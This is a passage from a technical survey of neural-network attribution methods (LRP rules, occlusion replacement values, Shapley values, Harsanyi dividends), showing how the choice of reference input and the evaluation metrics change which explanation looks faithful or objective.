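*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues) extends this to networks in which a ReLU separates the two layers. The method swaps the normalisation and the ReLU, adjusts the ReLU's threshold to compensate, and then merges the normalisation into the next layer.

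They tested the effect of canonization on four image classifiers. On DenseNet-121 with α = 2 and β = 1, canonization raised the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box from 0.68 to 0.81. It also raised a faithfulness score, which measures how much blurring the most relevant regions lowers the output, from 0.25 to 0.33. On EfficientNet-B0 with the same rule, canonization lowered both scores, from 0.79 to 0.73 and from 0.29 to 0.20. On ResNet-18, the faithfulness scores did not change.

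So the standard form makes two people who start from the same network more likely to get the same explanation, but that explanation is not reliably better. It also does not remove every redundancy. Merging linear layers would undo the construction by Rao and colleagues, but not the one with x₃, because its extra units are ReLUs.

### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Transformers contain two operations that the rules above do not cover. One is layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current input and so cannot be merged into a neighbouring layer. For example, if a layer has only two features, with values 3 and 1, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are 1 and −1. Any other pair in which the first feature is larger also gives 1 and −1. The derivatives are therefore zero, and a rule based on them would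 pass no relevance to the layer below.

The usual remedy is to treat the mean and standard deviation as constants. The first output is then x₁ − 2, and relevance can flow to x₁. But the propagation rule must again specify whether constants are assigned a share of the relevance. For an output relevance of 1, x₁ gets 3 if the constant is assigned its share and 1 if it is not.

The other operation is attention. At each position in a text or image, it computes a weighted average of "value" vectors from all positions, with weights that depend on the input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) distinguishes two ways to propagate relevance through attention. Conservative propagation (2022) and DAVE (2026) treat the attention weights as constants and pass relevance only through the value vectors. AttnLRP (2024) also propagates relevance through the steps that compute the weights.

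Freezing the attention weights means treating them as given when explaining the network. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, LRP with frozen weights assigns it no relevance for that effect. Like the choice of a reference input, this is a choice about what to hold constant, and the model does not determine it.

### How the settings change measured quality

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network, which can fail to separate classes. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the alpha-beta rule throughout VGG-16 to a picture of a cat and a dog, the heat maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted almost the same areas. By 2019, users had moved to composites, which typically use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers and the flat rule at the input. Kohlbrenner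 and colleagues found that composites placed a larger share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box than a single rule did. This measure assumes that the model relies on the object, so they first checked that covering the object lowered the score more than covering the background did.

Rao and colleagues tested how much γ alone affects LRP by trying six settings in the convolutional layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They used grids of four images from different classes and measured the share of a class's positive attribution that fell on the right image, where an even spread would score 0.25. Attributions were poorly localised for γ up to 0.01, especially at the input layer, and well localised for higher values, including the positive-only limit.

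Their explanation for this makes the result somewhat less impressive. If only positive contributions count, relevance keeps the sign it had near the output all the way down to the input, so the heat map largely repeats what the last layers already show. It leaves out the negative contributions in between, although they are part of the model's computation.

Pahde and colleagues ran a wider search, trying six values of γ in each of four groups of layers in a VGG-13 network. They tested all 1,296 combinations with and without canonization. Different measures of quality favoured different combinations, and the resulting heat maps visibly differed. The value of γ in the first few layers mainly determined how much the heat map changed when the input changed slightly. The value in the final layers had the most influence on whether explanations for different classes differed.

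The recent paper *Playing the Network Backward* compares attribution methods on the transformer image classifier ViT-B/16. It derives the alpha-beta rule from a two-player game on the network and adds new settings, including a "temperature" that concentrates relevance on the largest contributions. The test used 565 images with outlines of the objects. Except for the plain gradient and the standard alpha-beta rule, each method in the paper's table ran with the settings that localised objects best on a separate set of 50 images.

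| Method | Attribution on the object (higher is better) | Pixel-flipping score (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 2 | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Alpha-beta, tuned game version | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

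The pixel-flipping score tracks the model's output as the experimenters remove the highest-scoring pixels, so a low value suggests that those pixels mattered. A different method scores best in each column. The tuned version puts the most attribution on the object, but it does worse on pixel flipping than the standard alpha-beta rule and is more than four times as sensitive to small input changes. Tuning it for faithfulness instead improved its pixel-flipping score only to 6.78. On older networks, the epsilon rule scored best on pixel flipping for VGG-16 and the gamma rule for ResNet-50, so the best rule also depends on the architecture.

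The stability of the standard alpha-beta rule is less reassuring than it looks, because part of the heat map evidently comes from the input and the architecture instead of from anything the model learned. In another test, the experimenters replaced all of ViT-B/16's learned weights with random ones. The rank correlation between the heat maps before and after was still 0.454 for this rule, the highest of any method they tested.

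The alpha-beta rule divides a unit's relevance using fractions, so making all of the unit's weights ten times larger does not change the division. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) prove limits on the rule's scores that depend on β and the number of layers but not on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding limit for gradients grows with the weights. They argue that this makes the rule robust to large weights and explains why earlier tests found LRP so insensitive to randomised weights.

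## Occlusion and the choice of replacement value

Occlusion runs the model on the input and again with one feature replaced, and the difference between the two outputs is that feature's score:

Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ)

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced occlusion for image classifiers in 2014. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Occlusion needs no derivatives, so it works on any model. Unlike the scores of some LRP rules, its scores don't depend on how a network is built inside. But the explainer has to choose the replacement value x′ᵢ. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and 14 ways of removing them.

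### Four replacements for a number

In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input is (2, 1) and the output is 2. Suppose the training data consist of four rows, (0, −2), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 1), so the feature averages are still 2 and 0.

| Replacement | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 1 |
| Training mean | 0 | 1 |
| Random value from the data | 0 | 0.75 |
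| Random value consistent with the other feature | −1 | 0.5 |

Replacing a feature with zero measures how the output would change if the feature were zero. The output is 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (2, 0), so the scores are 2 and 1. Zero makes sense for a number of missed payments but not for age, because a loan applicant cannot be zero years old. Zero can also be a real value, and Ancona and colleagues point out that the model then cannot distinguish it from a placeholder for a missing feature.

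Replacing a feature with its training mean measures how much the feature's departure from its average matters. The first feature is exactly average, so it scores zero however the model uses it. The mean can also be an impossible value. If 30% of applicants own a home, the mean for home ownership is 0.3, but each applicant's value must be 0 or 1. According to *Explaining by Removing*, the output at the mean can stand in for the model's average output without the feature if the features are independent and the model is linear, which is rarely true of the models people want to explain.

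Drawing the replacement value at random from the data avoids the second assumption. The explainer takes the feature's value from a random training row, keeps the other features fixed, runs the model, and averages the outputs over many draws. For the second feature in the example, the four outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.25, so its score is 0.75. Although each value comes from the data, the resulting combinations may be unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience.

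To avoid such combinations, the explainer can restrict the draw to values that are consistent with the other features. Two training rows have a second feature of 1, and their first features are 2 and 4. The average output is therefore 3, and the first feature scores 2 − 3 = −1. The score is now negative because 2 is average overall but low among rows with a second feature of 1. With this replacement, the score measures how far the feature's actual value moves the prediction from what we would expect given the other features.

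The altered inputs are then realistic, if the explainer can identify values consistent with the rest of the input. When there are many features, few training rows match the input exactly, so the explainer usually needs a second model to generate plausible values, and its errors affect the scores. One such method fills in an image patch based on the surrounding pixels. Ancona and colleagues call it extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed replacement.

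Consistent values can also hide the effects of strongly related features. If two features are always equal, the only value of the first that is consistent with the second is the one it already has. Replacing either feature then changes nothing, so both score zero even if the model is x₁ + x₂.

### Replacements for words

For text, an explainer can set a word's embedding to zero, with the problems described earlier, or change the text itself.

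Deletion compares the model's output on the original text with its output on the shorter text. The shorter text can be a fragment ("a good film" without "film") or a normal phrase with the opposite meaning ("not good" without "not"). Deletion also moves every later word one position earlier, which may cause part of the change in output.

Replacing a word with a padding token keeps the other words in their original positions. A padding token is a filler symbol that software adds to make texts equally long, usually with a mask that stops the model from attending to it. With the mask, occlusion shows what the model computes from the remaining words. But padding normally comes before or after a text, so a gap in the middle of a sentence is unlike the model's usual input. Without the mask, the model has to process a symbol that may have had no meaning in training.

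Replacing a word with a mask token is meant to test what the model would predict if the input showed that a word was there but not which one. This suits BERT, a 2018 language model trained to predict words hidden behind such tokens. However, a classifier built on BERT is usually trained on complete texts, without mask tokens. Many language models have no mask token at all. For Llama 3.1, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replaced each hidden word with the made-up string "UNKWORDS".

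For text, the equivalent of using a consistent value is to average the output over words that are likely in that position according to a language model. This produces mostly natural sentences, but the likely words may include synonyms of the original word, which make it look unimportant.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, blocked attention and mask tokens. Averaging makes the results less dependent on any one replacement, but it combines measurements of three different effects.

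### How models react to unrealistic inputs

Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan in which an image classifier correctly detects a tumour. When they cover parts of the scan away from the tumour with black squares, the classifier switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An occlusion score would suggest that the covered parts contained evidence of a tumour.

This is an example of what they call missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions when features are missing. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after features are randomly removed. The measure also includes some reasonable shifts: if most scans in a dataset are healthy, a good model that can see almost nothing should predict "healthy". The scan with the visible tumour is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the overall shift.

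They found that the bias depended strongly on the share of features removed. Changing the replacement, for example from black to the average pixel value or from a placeholder word to deletion, did not reliably reduce it. XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, has built-in support for missing values, but using this support made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also object that unrealistic inputs make scores depend on a model's random starting weights and training settings. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative and explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. That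 output depends largely on the starting weights and training settings, so two models that agree on every real word can still give different scores.

Sara Hooker and colleagues argued earlier that we cannot tell whether the output fell because the model lost information or because the input was unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is not ambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the feature caused the change. They think the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but part of the score does not.

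Their remedy is to train on altered inputs as well. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with at least half of the words removed and the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to removed words. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and train a small linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions for altered inputs match those for the originals. Both remedies change the function being explained, so the scores describe the retrained or corrected model and are useful only to someone willing to use that model.

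### Interactions and redundancy

Even with a sensible replacement value, occlusion scores need not sum to the change in output. In the running example, replacing features with zero gives the same scores as Input×Gradient, (2, 1), which sum to 3, while the output changes by 2.

The excess comes from an interaction between the features. Starting from (0, 0), setting only the first feature to its actual value raises the output to 1, and setting only the second leaves it at 0. Setting both raises it to 2, so one unit of output requires both features. Replacing either feature with 0 removes that unit, so occlusion includes it in both scores, giving 1 + 1 = 2 for the first feature and 0 + 1 = 1 for the second.

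Ancona and colleagues show that an occlusion score with zero replacement equals the feature's value times its average derivative as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. In the example, that derivative is 1 throughout the move for both features, the same as at the input, so occlusion and Input×Gradient agree. With mean replacement, the first feature already equals its replacement and cannot interact with the second. The scores (0, 1) therefore add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the mean, with no excess.

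Interactions can also make scores too small. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

at the input (1, 1). We can think of a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "wonderful", and a review that contains both. Removing one word leaves the output at 1, so both words score zero. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Each word would contribute 1 on its own, but the interaction is −1 and cancels that contribution in both scores.

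Occlusion solves the problem of saturation in a single feature. With zero as the replacement, the feature in the flat function described earlier gets its full credit of 1. But occlusion fails when either of two features is enough to saturate the output. *Explaining by Removing* warns that correlated features can each score near zero although they matter collectively. For example, in a credit model with separate columns for monthly and annual income, both columns could score near zero even though the model uses income.

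### How many features to remove together

Removing both words at once would show that they matter, so the explainer also has to decide which features to group. Some grouping is almost unavoidable. Ancona and colleagues removed all three colour values of a pixel together, and all the numbers in a word's embedding. Tabular data often store a category such as region in several yes/no columns, and setting only the active column to zero would describe an applicant with no region.

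Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes, and the heat map focused on the main subject only with the larger squares. A large square can cover all the redundant evidence for an object, but its score does not show which pixels inside it mattered. It also takes the input further from real data, which matters because the bias Sridhar and colleagues measured depends on how much of the input is missing.

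If the features interact, no set of scores can be right for every group size. Ancona and colleagues define Sensitivity-n as the property that, for every group of n features, the scores add up to the change in output from removing the whole group. Occlusion satisfies it for n = 1 by construction, and completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. They prove that the methods they compared satisfy it for all n only on linear models. In the running example, n = 1 requires the scores (2, 1), which sum to 3, but n = 2 requires a sum of 2.

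In a test on a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit and occlusion did not. When the experimenters set the highest-scoring pixels to zero one after another, the output at first changed faster with occlusion's ranking, but from about 20 pixels on, the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. This is probably because no single pixel in the middle matters much, but many of them together do.

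How much this matters depends on the model. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, occlusion and the gradient methods all predicted the effect of removing groups of words almost perfectly, at nearly every group size. Each word affected the network's output almost independently of the others, so there was little interaction to misattribute.

### Comparison with Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the choice of a single group size by averaging over all of them. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses only one subset, with every other feature present. With zero as the reference, the Shapley values in the running example are (1.5, 0.5), because each feature gets half of the interaction. In the example with two redundant words, each gets 1/2. The scores now add up to the total change in the model's output, but calculating them exactly takes far more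 runs of the model than occlusion, which needs only d + 1 for d features if the replacement is fixed.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that occlusion and Shapley values can both be seen as fitting a simple additive model to the outputs for altered inputs. They differ in which altered inputs they include and how much weight each gets. In the running example, the occlusion scores correctly predict the output after removing either feature, but for removing both they predict 2 − 3 = −1 when the output is 0. The Shapley values correctly predict the output when both are removed, but their predictions are 0.5 too high when only one is. Han and colleagues proved that any explanation of a model that is not additive in this way fits badly on some set of altered inputs. It therefore makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without saying which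 alterations matter.

Shapley values also rely more on unrealistic inputs than occlusion does. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time. The Shapley calculation gives equal weight to every group size, so on average about half of the other features are missing when it measures a feature's effect.

Averaging over subsets does not settle the choice of replacement. With the training mean as the reference, the Shapley values in the running example are (0, 1), the same as the occlusion scores, so the first feature again goes from most important to irrelevant. If replacements are drawn to be consistent with the remaining features, Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the two features are always equal, their average is 1, and both are 3 in the input. Knowing either feature raises the expected output from 1 to 3, so each gets a Shapley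 value of 1. If the replacements come from random rows instead, the Shapley values are 2 and 0. Occlusion with consistent replacements gives both features a score of 0.

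## How objectiveness is measured

Shapley values are also used to judge other attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test methods on ordinary image classifiers, for which nobody knows the correct attribution. They chose the Shapley value as the standard because it is the only way to divide the output that meets a short list of requirements, such as completeness and equal scores for features that the model treats equally. They call an attribution objective if it has little bias relative to the Shapley values.

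### Bias relative to Shapley values

Zhang and colleagues estimate the Shapley values by sampling. With m samples, the estimate for one pixel has variance σ²/m, which is too high for it to serve as a standard. They therefore average the estimates over a set S of |S| pixels, which lowers the variance to σ²/(m|S|). An image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 1,024 pixels, so averaging over a tenth of them cuts the variance by a factor of about 100.

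The set S contains the pixels with the highest scores, or those with the lowest, according to the method under test. Errors tend to be largest there, since a pixel may owe its extreme score to an error. The bias is

M = average over images of (1/|S|) · |Σᵢ sᵢ/‖s‖ − Σᵢ aᵢ/‖a‖|

Both sums run over the pixels in S. The estimated Shapley value of pixel i is sᵢ, and its score under the method is aᵢ. The norms ‖s‖ and ‖a‖ are the square roots of the sums of squares of these values over the whole picture. Dividing by the norms removes the overall scale, which matters because many methods only give relative scores.

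Averaging over S can hide errors inside it. Suppose four features have Shapley values of (3, 1, 0, 0) and a method gives them (1, 3, 0, 0). The top half consists of the first two features, whose values add up to 4 in both lists, and the two lists have the same norm. The bias is therefore zero, even though the method ranks the wrong feature first.

The averaging also doesn't correct the length ‖s‖, which sampling noise in every pixel makes too large. Even the exact Shapley values would therefore show a small bias when compared with their own estimates.

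Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods:

- plain gradients, Input×Gradient and Guided Backprop
- LRP with the epsilon rule
- DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a backward pass like DeepLIFT's
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs
- Pert, which trains a mask over the picture
- CAM and Grad-CAM, which score the features of a late layer

Zhang and colleagues did not test occlusion. They ran the methods they did test on five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and five trained on objects cropped from Pascal VOC 2012 photographs, with 1,000 Shapley samples per CIFAR-10 picture and 100 per VOC picture. They left Pert and CAM out of the bias test because these methods give no negative scores. They have no LRP results for the ResNets because they knew of no propagation rules for some ResNet layers.

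The table gives the bias, multiplied by 1,000, for the four networks where both Input×Gradient and LRP ran. The scores depend on the number of pixels, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Network | Input×Gradient, top 10% | LRP, top 10% | Input×Gradient, bottom 10% | LRP, bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 40.6 | 41.6 | 49.1 | 42.7 |
| AlexNet (VOC) | 5.1 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
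| VGG-16 (VOC) | 6.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| VGG-19 (VOC) | 6.7 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

LRP has the lower bias in seven of the eight comparisons. For the ResNets, Zhang and colleagues name Input×Gradient and Guided Backprop as the least biased methods, though this holds better for large sets of pixels than for those with the most extreme scores. On the CIFAR-10 network ResNet-20, LIME's bias was 27 for the top 10% of pixels and 18 for the bottom 10%, compared with 40 and 64 for Input×Gradient. Zhang and colleagues give little weight to LIME's numbers because it assigns every pixel in a patch the same score, which makes the most extreme pixels hard to identify.

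The two methods in the table are related, since LRP's epsilon rule can reproduce Input×Gradient in ReLU networks when ε is negligible. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1. They also scaled each method's attributions to length 1 and measured the distance between them, where 0 means identical and 1.41 means at right angles. The distance between LRP and Input×Gradient was 0.72 on LeNet, 0.83 on AlexNet, 1.26 on VGG-16 and 1.34 on VGG-19. Part of this may come from how the software treats constants, but the most likely cause is ε, which absorbs some relevance at every layer and so has a larger effect in deeper networks. If so, the lower bias measured for LRP would apply to this setting of ε and not necessarily to LRP in general.

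### The yardstick has a reference too

Zhang and colleagues calculate Shapley values by replacing each removed pixel with the average pixel value over the images, so their standard measures contributions relative to an average image. The requirements that uniquely define the Shapley value determine how to divide f(x) − f(x′) among the features, but they don't determine which reference input x′ to use.

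In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (2, 1), the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5) when the reference input is zero and (0, 1) when it is the training mean. The table compares these values with the Input×Gradient scores before and after centring the first feature. It also shows the bias of the top-scoring feature.

| Input×Gradient scores | Shapley values relative to zero | Shapley values relative to the mean |
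|---|---|---|
| Original coding, (2, 1) | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| First feature centred, (0, 1) | 0.68 | 0 |

Each version looks objective when measured against the standard that uses the same reference, and badly biased when measured against the other. The effect on the image experiments depends on the preprocessing. If the pixel values were centred, the implicit zero reference of Input×Gradient was already the mean image. Otherwise, some of the measured bias comes from the difference between references, and a method could be exactly right for its own reference and still be measured as biased.

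Zhang and colleagues argue that their standard is impartial because LRP had much lower bias than DeepSHAP, even though DeepSHAP was designed to estimate Shapley values. This reasonably answers the objection that any Shapley-based method would automatically score best, but it does not address whether the mean image is the right reference input.

### Reproducing the output for every subset

A second definition of objectiveness is much stricter and doesn't use an averaged set of pixels. In *Towards Axiomatic, Hierarchical, and Symbolic Explanation for Deep Models*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) started from the problem that two models can give the same outputs and still work differently. They trained one VGG-11 image classifier to copy the outputs of another, then compared their Grad-CAM heat maps. The copy relied on visibly different parts of the pictures.

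They therefore require an explanation to match the model's output changes as well. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all others have their reference values, and let g(S) be what the explanation predicts for the same case. The explanation is objective if

g(S₂) − g(S₁) = v(S₂) − v(S₁)

whenever S₂ contains S₁ and at least one more feature. With ten features, this amounts to 58,025 equations.

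Ren and colleagues prove that one set of numbers satisfies them all, the Harsanyi dividends, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L), summed over all subsets L of S

The dividend I(S) is what the features in S contribute jointly, beyond the contributions of every smaller group among them. In a language model, for example, the three words of "take it easy" may together have a large dividend, which vanishes if any of them is missing. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares when each dividend is split equally among the features in its group.

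Ren and colleagues conclude from these proofs that each well-trained model has, in theory, a unique objective explanation. The explanation is unique only for a given reference input. In the running example, the dividends are as follows.

| Group of features | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (2, 0), the mean |
|---|---|---|
| None (output at the reference) | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
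| Both together | 1 | 0 |

Both columns satisfy every equation and add up to the output, 2. In the first column, half of the output comes from the first feature and half from an interaction, whereas in the second the first feature contributes nothing and there is no interaction.

Ren and colleagues point out that the number of strong interactions depends on the reference as well as on the model. Their method starts with each feature's mean and then adjusts these reference values to shrink the weaker interactions, which makes the explanation shorter. On a dataset of television news recordings, the adjusted references left fewer strong interactions than the mean did. This is a sensible aim for an explanation that people have to read, but it means that the person explaining the model has chosen the reference to make the explanation short.

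### How the three methods score on this test

An ordinary attribution has one number per feature and none for groups, so its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores in it. Ren and colleagues measure the average squared error over all subsets:

ρ = average over S of (v(S) − Σᵢ aᵢ)², with the inner sum over the features in S

The 2021 version of the work called its error measure non-objectiveness. The published version, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2023), uses the term faithfulness instead, and its supplementary experiments call ρ unfaithfulness. The new name fits better because the test keeps the reference fixed and so cannot detect a dependence on it.

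In the running example with a reference of zero, the output is 0 with no features, 1 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 2 with both. Input×Gradient and occlusion both give attributions of (2, 1), which predict outputs of 0, 2, 1 and 3, so their average squared error is 0.75. The Shapley values have an average squared error of 0.125.

The experiments on text used an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and a convolutional network (CNN), both trained to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset). For images, the experimenters used a ResNet-18 trained to detect eyeglasses and divided each face by hand into parts that served as features.

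| Model | Input×Gradient | LRP | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, sentiment | 1,000 | 258 | 65.9 | 15.8 |
| CNN, sentiment | 38.5 | 210 | 577 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-18, eyeglasses | 510,000 | 358 | 290 | 1.57 |

The most faithful of the three methods depends on the network, even when both networks are small and trained on the same sentences for the same task. Occlusion has the smallest error on the LSTM, followed by LRP and then Input×Gradient, and this order is reversed on the CNN.

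Ren and colleagues also tested networks trained on three tabular datasets: census incomes, bicycle rentals and the television recordings. LRP's errors on these ranged from 1.4 to 152. To give each method completeness, the researchers then rescaled the scores of Input×Gradient, LRP and occlusion to add up to 1. This usually lowered the error. For Input×Gradient, it fell from 78.2 to 26.7 in one case but rose from 2.3 to 4.0 in another.

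The dividends had errors below 10⁻¹¹ on the text and image models. Errors this small are expected because the dividends reproduce the outputs by construction. There are 2ⁿ dividends for the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, while an attribution has only n numbers. The error grows if one keeps only the strongest interactions, which is necessary for a readable explanation.

The formula also ignores the model's output at the reference input, v(∅). With no features present, an attribution predicts 0, but the model outputs v(∅). In the running example with the mean as the reference, v(∅) = 1. Occlusion with the same reference gives (0, 1), which describes every change in the output exactly, but its error is 1, the same as for the Input×Gradient scores of (2, 1). Adding v(∅) to the predictions changes the error to 0 for occlusion and 2 for Input×Gradient. In the 2021 comparison, Ren and colleagues added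 this constant only for the Shapley values, so its absence may explain some of the other methods' apparent disadvantage.

A test with known answers gives the dividends better support. Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions such as x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, whose variables are all 0 or 1, and found that the strongest interactions matched the terms perfectly. The match was still 82% for networks trained on the television data with new labels made from and/or rules, where a network may not have learned the rule. But the functions come with an obvious reference, since setting a variable to 0 removes exactly the terms that contain it, while features such as income and age have no such value.

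Even with a fixed reference, the dividends can change when a network is retrained. Pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their starting weights had an overlap of 0.37 on the television data and 0.25 on the census data (1 would mean identical interactions). Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs to the training data, raised the overlap to 0.63 and 0.50. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) proves that two general criteria lead to sparse interactions of the same kind, and finds that most inputs in a range of models meet them.

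### Measuring the disagreement between references

Neither definition measures how much an attribution depends on its reference. A more direct way is to keep the model, the input and the method fixed, compute one attribution for each of m admissible references, and average the disagreement over all pairs:

D = 2/(m(m − 1)) · Σ (1 − sim(A, B)), summed over all pairs of attributions A and B

A reference is admissible if a competent explainer could defend it for the data. The similarity between two attribution lists can be measured by their cosine, which is the sum of their feature-by-feature products divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

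In the running example, occlusion gives (2, 1) with zero as the reference and (0, 1) with the mean. The sum of products is 1 and the lengths are √5 and 1, so the cosine similarity is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and D is 0.55. The two attributions rank the features in opposite order, so they have no top feature in common. Input×Gradient gives (2, 1) before centring and (0, 1) after, so its D is also 0.55.

Two attributions can have a cosine similarity of 0.45 and still disagree about which feature mattered most. The cosine also ignores overall size, so (0, 1) and (0, 0.75) have a similarity of 1. Comparisons of rankings ignore sizes altogether, and with many features the result can depend mostly on the order of scores close to zero. The overlap between top features is easy to interpret but needs to be compared with chance, because two random lists of three out of ten features share 0.9 features on average.

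D also depends on which references are on the list. The earlier section on occlusion used two more replacements. Replacing a feature with a random value from the data gave scores of (0, 0.75), and replacing it with a random value consistent with the other feature gave (−1, 0.5).

| Replacements compared | Average cosine similarity | D |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Zero, mean, random | 0.63 | 0.37 |
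| Zero, mean, random, consistent | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Adding the random replacement lowers D because the replacement points in the same direction as the mean. Someone could therefore make a method look stable by filling the list with near-duplicates. Reporting the largest disagreement as well helps, because it can't fall when the list grows. In the last row, the largest disagreement is 1.6, between zero and the consistent value.

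SAM, a 2020 study of image classifiers by Naman Bansal, Chirag Agarwal and Anh Nguyen, examined how sensitive attribution methods are to their hyperparameters (the settings that users choose or tune). Many methods were highly sensitive, in some cases even to the random seed. The usual accuracy scores, averaged over a whole dataset, did not reveal this. If a setting improves the explanations of some pictures and worsens others, the average can stay the same even though every individual explanation changes. Disagreement should therefore be computed for each input before averaging.

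### Why agreement is not enough

A program could ignore the model and give every feature of every input a score of 1. Its attributions would be the same for all references, so D = 0, a perfect result. The flat LRP rule comes close to this, since it gives (1, 1) in both codings of the running example.

A low D is therefore useful only with a faithfulness check. One such check is the squared error over subsets, using the attribution's own reference and adding v(∅). Checking a single input may not be enough. At (2, 1) with a reference of zero, the constant scores (1, 1) have an error of 0.25, lower than occlusion's 0.75, because they happen to add up to the right total. At (0, 1), the output is 0 whichever features are present. Occlusion correctly gives (0, 0) and has no error, while the constant scores have an error of 1.5. Averaged over the two inputs, the error is 0.375 for occlusion and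 0.875 for the constant scores.

Disagreement and error should stay separate numbers. A weighted sum of the two would need a weight, which is another arbitrary choice.

### Deletion and insertion tests

The most common faithfulness checks need fewer runs of the model. Deletion tests, such as the pixel flipping described in the section on LRP, remove the highest-scoring features first, and a faster drop in the output means a better score. Insertion tests start from the reference and add the features in the same order, so a faster rise is better.

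Both tests need replacement values, and therefore a reference. With only two features, the tests differ only in the output after the first step.

| Test | Reference | First feature goes first | Second feature goes first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Zero | 0 | 1 | First feature on top |
| Deletion | Mean | 2 | 1 | Second feature on top |
| Insertion | Zero | 1 | 0 | First feature on top |
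| Insertion | Mean | 1 | 2 | Second feature on top |

The deletion and insertion tests both favour the occlusion ranking computed with the same reference as the test, whether that is zero or the mean. Running both tests does not expose this dependence, because they agree in each case. A paper that compares explanation methods using a single replacement value may therefore partly be measuring which method's reference matches the test's.

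Running the test with several references shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on the reference. If it does, the test has not established which method is best. Testing each attribution with its own reference instead would be fair to the methods, but each test would measure something different, and the results could not show which reference to use.

Zhang and colleagues used a related test on images. They blanked out the pixels with the weakest scores, up to 5% of the total attribution, and measured how much the last convolutional layer changed. The replacement was again the average pixel value. A small change means that the remaining pixels held most of what the network used. On VGG-16, LRP had the lowest bias relative to the Shapley values but did worst of the seven methods in this test, with a change of 1.26 against 0.98 for LIME. The test blanked about 30% of the pixels on average.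 For noisy attributions, these were scattered over nearly the whole image, which destroys the context that the network needs and may partly explain LRP's result.

### When a robustness score blames the method

Robustness scores compare attributions for different inputs, so they can also penalize a method for justified changes. Zhang and colleagues covered the left, right, top and bottom half of each picture in turn and measured how much the attributions of the visible pixels changed, relative to the length of the original attribution. On VGG-16 the change was 0.24 for Guided Backprop, 0.38 for both LRP and Input×Gradient, and 3.60 for LIME. They concede that some of this change is justified, since covering half a picture removes context.

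In the running example, occlusion with zero gives the second feature a score of 1 at (2, 1). If we replace the first feature with zero, the input becomes (0, 1) and the second feature's score falls to 0. All of this change is justified, because the second feature makes no difference to the model's output when the first is zero. A method that still gave the second feature a score of 1 would be wrong, even though it would appear perfectly robust.

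Kiourti and colleagues count two inputs as similar only if the model's scores for them are nearly equal. Their rule would exclude this pair, since the output drops from 2 to 0, but it would not exclude every such case. At (1, 2) the output is also 2, but occlusion with zero gives (1, 2) instead of (2, 1). The ranking flips between two inputs with the same output, although both attributions are correct for their reference.

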